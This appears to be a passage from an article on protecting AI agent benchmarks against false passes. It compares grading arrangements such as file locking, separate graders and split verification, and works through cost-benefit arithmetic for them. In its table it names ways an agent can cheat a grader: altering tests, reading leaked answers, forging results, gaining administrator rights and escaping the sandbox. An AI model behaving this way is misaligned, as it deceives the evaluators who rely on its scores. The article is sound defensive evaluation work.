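Stricter grading can change what a benchmark covers. Of the 22 tasks that SplitBench could not convert, 21 came from Terminal-Bench, which lost nearly a quarter of its 89 tasks. Many of these required a running server, special system privileges or a speed target, so the remaining tasks are a weaker test of an agent's skill as a system administrator. Houlamy and colleagues expect the same difficulty with agents that operate a browser or a desktop, because the result of many of their tasks is the state of a running system. An evaluator can keep such tasks under an ordinary grader, but should report their scores separately.

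Separation also limits feedback. SplitBench sends its results only to the operator, whereas a programmer at work usually sees which tests failed and tries again. An agent that is good at repairing its mistakes may therefore look weaker than it would in practice. Showing the agent each result would make the test more realistic, but every result reveals something about the hidden tests, and an agent with unlimited attempts could work out the expected answers. A compromise is to allow a few attempts on one set of hidden tests and calculate the final score from another.

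Restricted tools may also lower an honest agent's score. The two models that Houlamy and colleagues tested still passed about as many tasks under SplitBench's limits on web search, network access and installed software as they did with the original graders. The effect could be larger for work that depends on current documentation. DeepSeek's platform can change a sandbox's network permissions during a task, so an evaluator could allow access to a package site only during the stage that needs it.

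### Five arrangements compared

The table describes each arrangement in its usual form. A careful operator can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Faults closed | Faults left open | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | None inside the sandbox | Altered tests, leaked answers, forged results, interference between test cases | Wrong decisions based on false scores |
| File locking | Changes to locked files; leaked answers, if the lock also blocks reading | Forged results from code that runs beside the tests; everything, if the agent gains administrator rights | Setting permissions for each task; extra trusted checks |
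| Separate grader | Altered tools, background processes and test files left in the agent's environment | Forged results, once submitted code runs beside the tests | A second environment for every run |
| Split verification | Forged verdicts, leaks of hidden answers, interference between test cases | Public answers, faked implementations, misuse of permitted services, sandbox escapes | Rewriting each task's grader; losing tasks that do not fit |
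| Independent physical sensing | False reports from the agent's software; tricks that fool only one kind of sensor | Causes that affect all the sensors; damage or shortcuts that produce the right reading | Equipment, calibration and staff time |

As Zheng and colleagues point out, an agent can stay within every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success. Spending on better tests may therefore prevent more false passes than spending on stronger isolation, especially when the grader is already separate.

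### When a false pass costs more than preventing it

Let p₀ be the chance that a run ends in a false pass without the protection, and p₁ the chance with it. Let L be the average loss from one false pass, and C the added cost per run. The protection pays for itself when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

A team might run a benchmark every night to check whether its coding agent has become worse. Converting a task costs $10 and the team runs each task 100 times, so conversion costs 10 cents a run. Extra machine time adds 2 cents. Another company might use a safety test before it lets an agent issue refunds without approval. Each run of that test needs $5 of additional computing and engineering, and 15 minutes of human review at $60 an hour. In both cases, we assume that the protection lowers the false-pass rate from 2% to 0.5%.

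| | Nightly benchmark | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost per run (C) | $0.12 | $20 |
| Loss at which the protection breaks even | $8 | about $1,333 |
| Assumed loss from a false pass (L) | $1 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss avoided per run | $0.015 | $75 |
| Worth paying for? | No | Yes |

Separation would not be worth the expense for the nightly benchmark, even if the team ran each task 10,000 times, because the machine time alone costs more than the 1.5 cents saved. Comparing the test files' digests before and after each run is much cheaper and may be enough.

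The answer changes if the same benchmark decides which agent the company buys. Suppose the comparison takes 1,000 runs, false passes have a 10% chance of putting the worse agent first, and choosing that agent would cost $10,000. The expected loss is then $1,000, while protecting all the runs costs $120. The protection is worth buying if it prevents at least an eighth of that loss.

A protection also adds cost when it wrongly fails good work. SplitBench wrongly rejected the submitted files in seven of 1,381 comparisons, or about 0.5%. If each wrong failure in the safety test cost $500 to investigate, that error rate would add about $2.50 per run and leave the decision unchanged.

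The false-pass rate is usually the least certain number. If the protection lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points, the safety test would avoid $5 of expected loss per run, and the $20 would not be worth paying. Even after 149 clean results from a perfect check, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 2%, so it is prudent to use that limit when calculating for a safety test.

For some failures, such as an agent shutting down part of a power grid, nobody can credibly estimate L. The evaluator can instead set the highest false-pass rate it will accept and choose the cheapest arrangement that meets it. Showing that the arrangement meets this limit can itself be expensive. For 95% confidence that false passes occur in no more than one run in 1,000, an evaluator would need 2,995 perfectly checked runs without a false pass.
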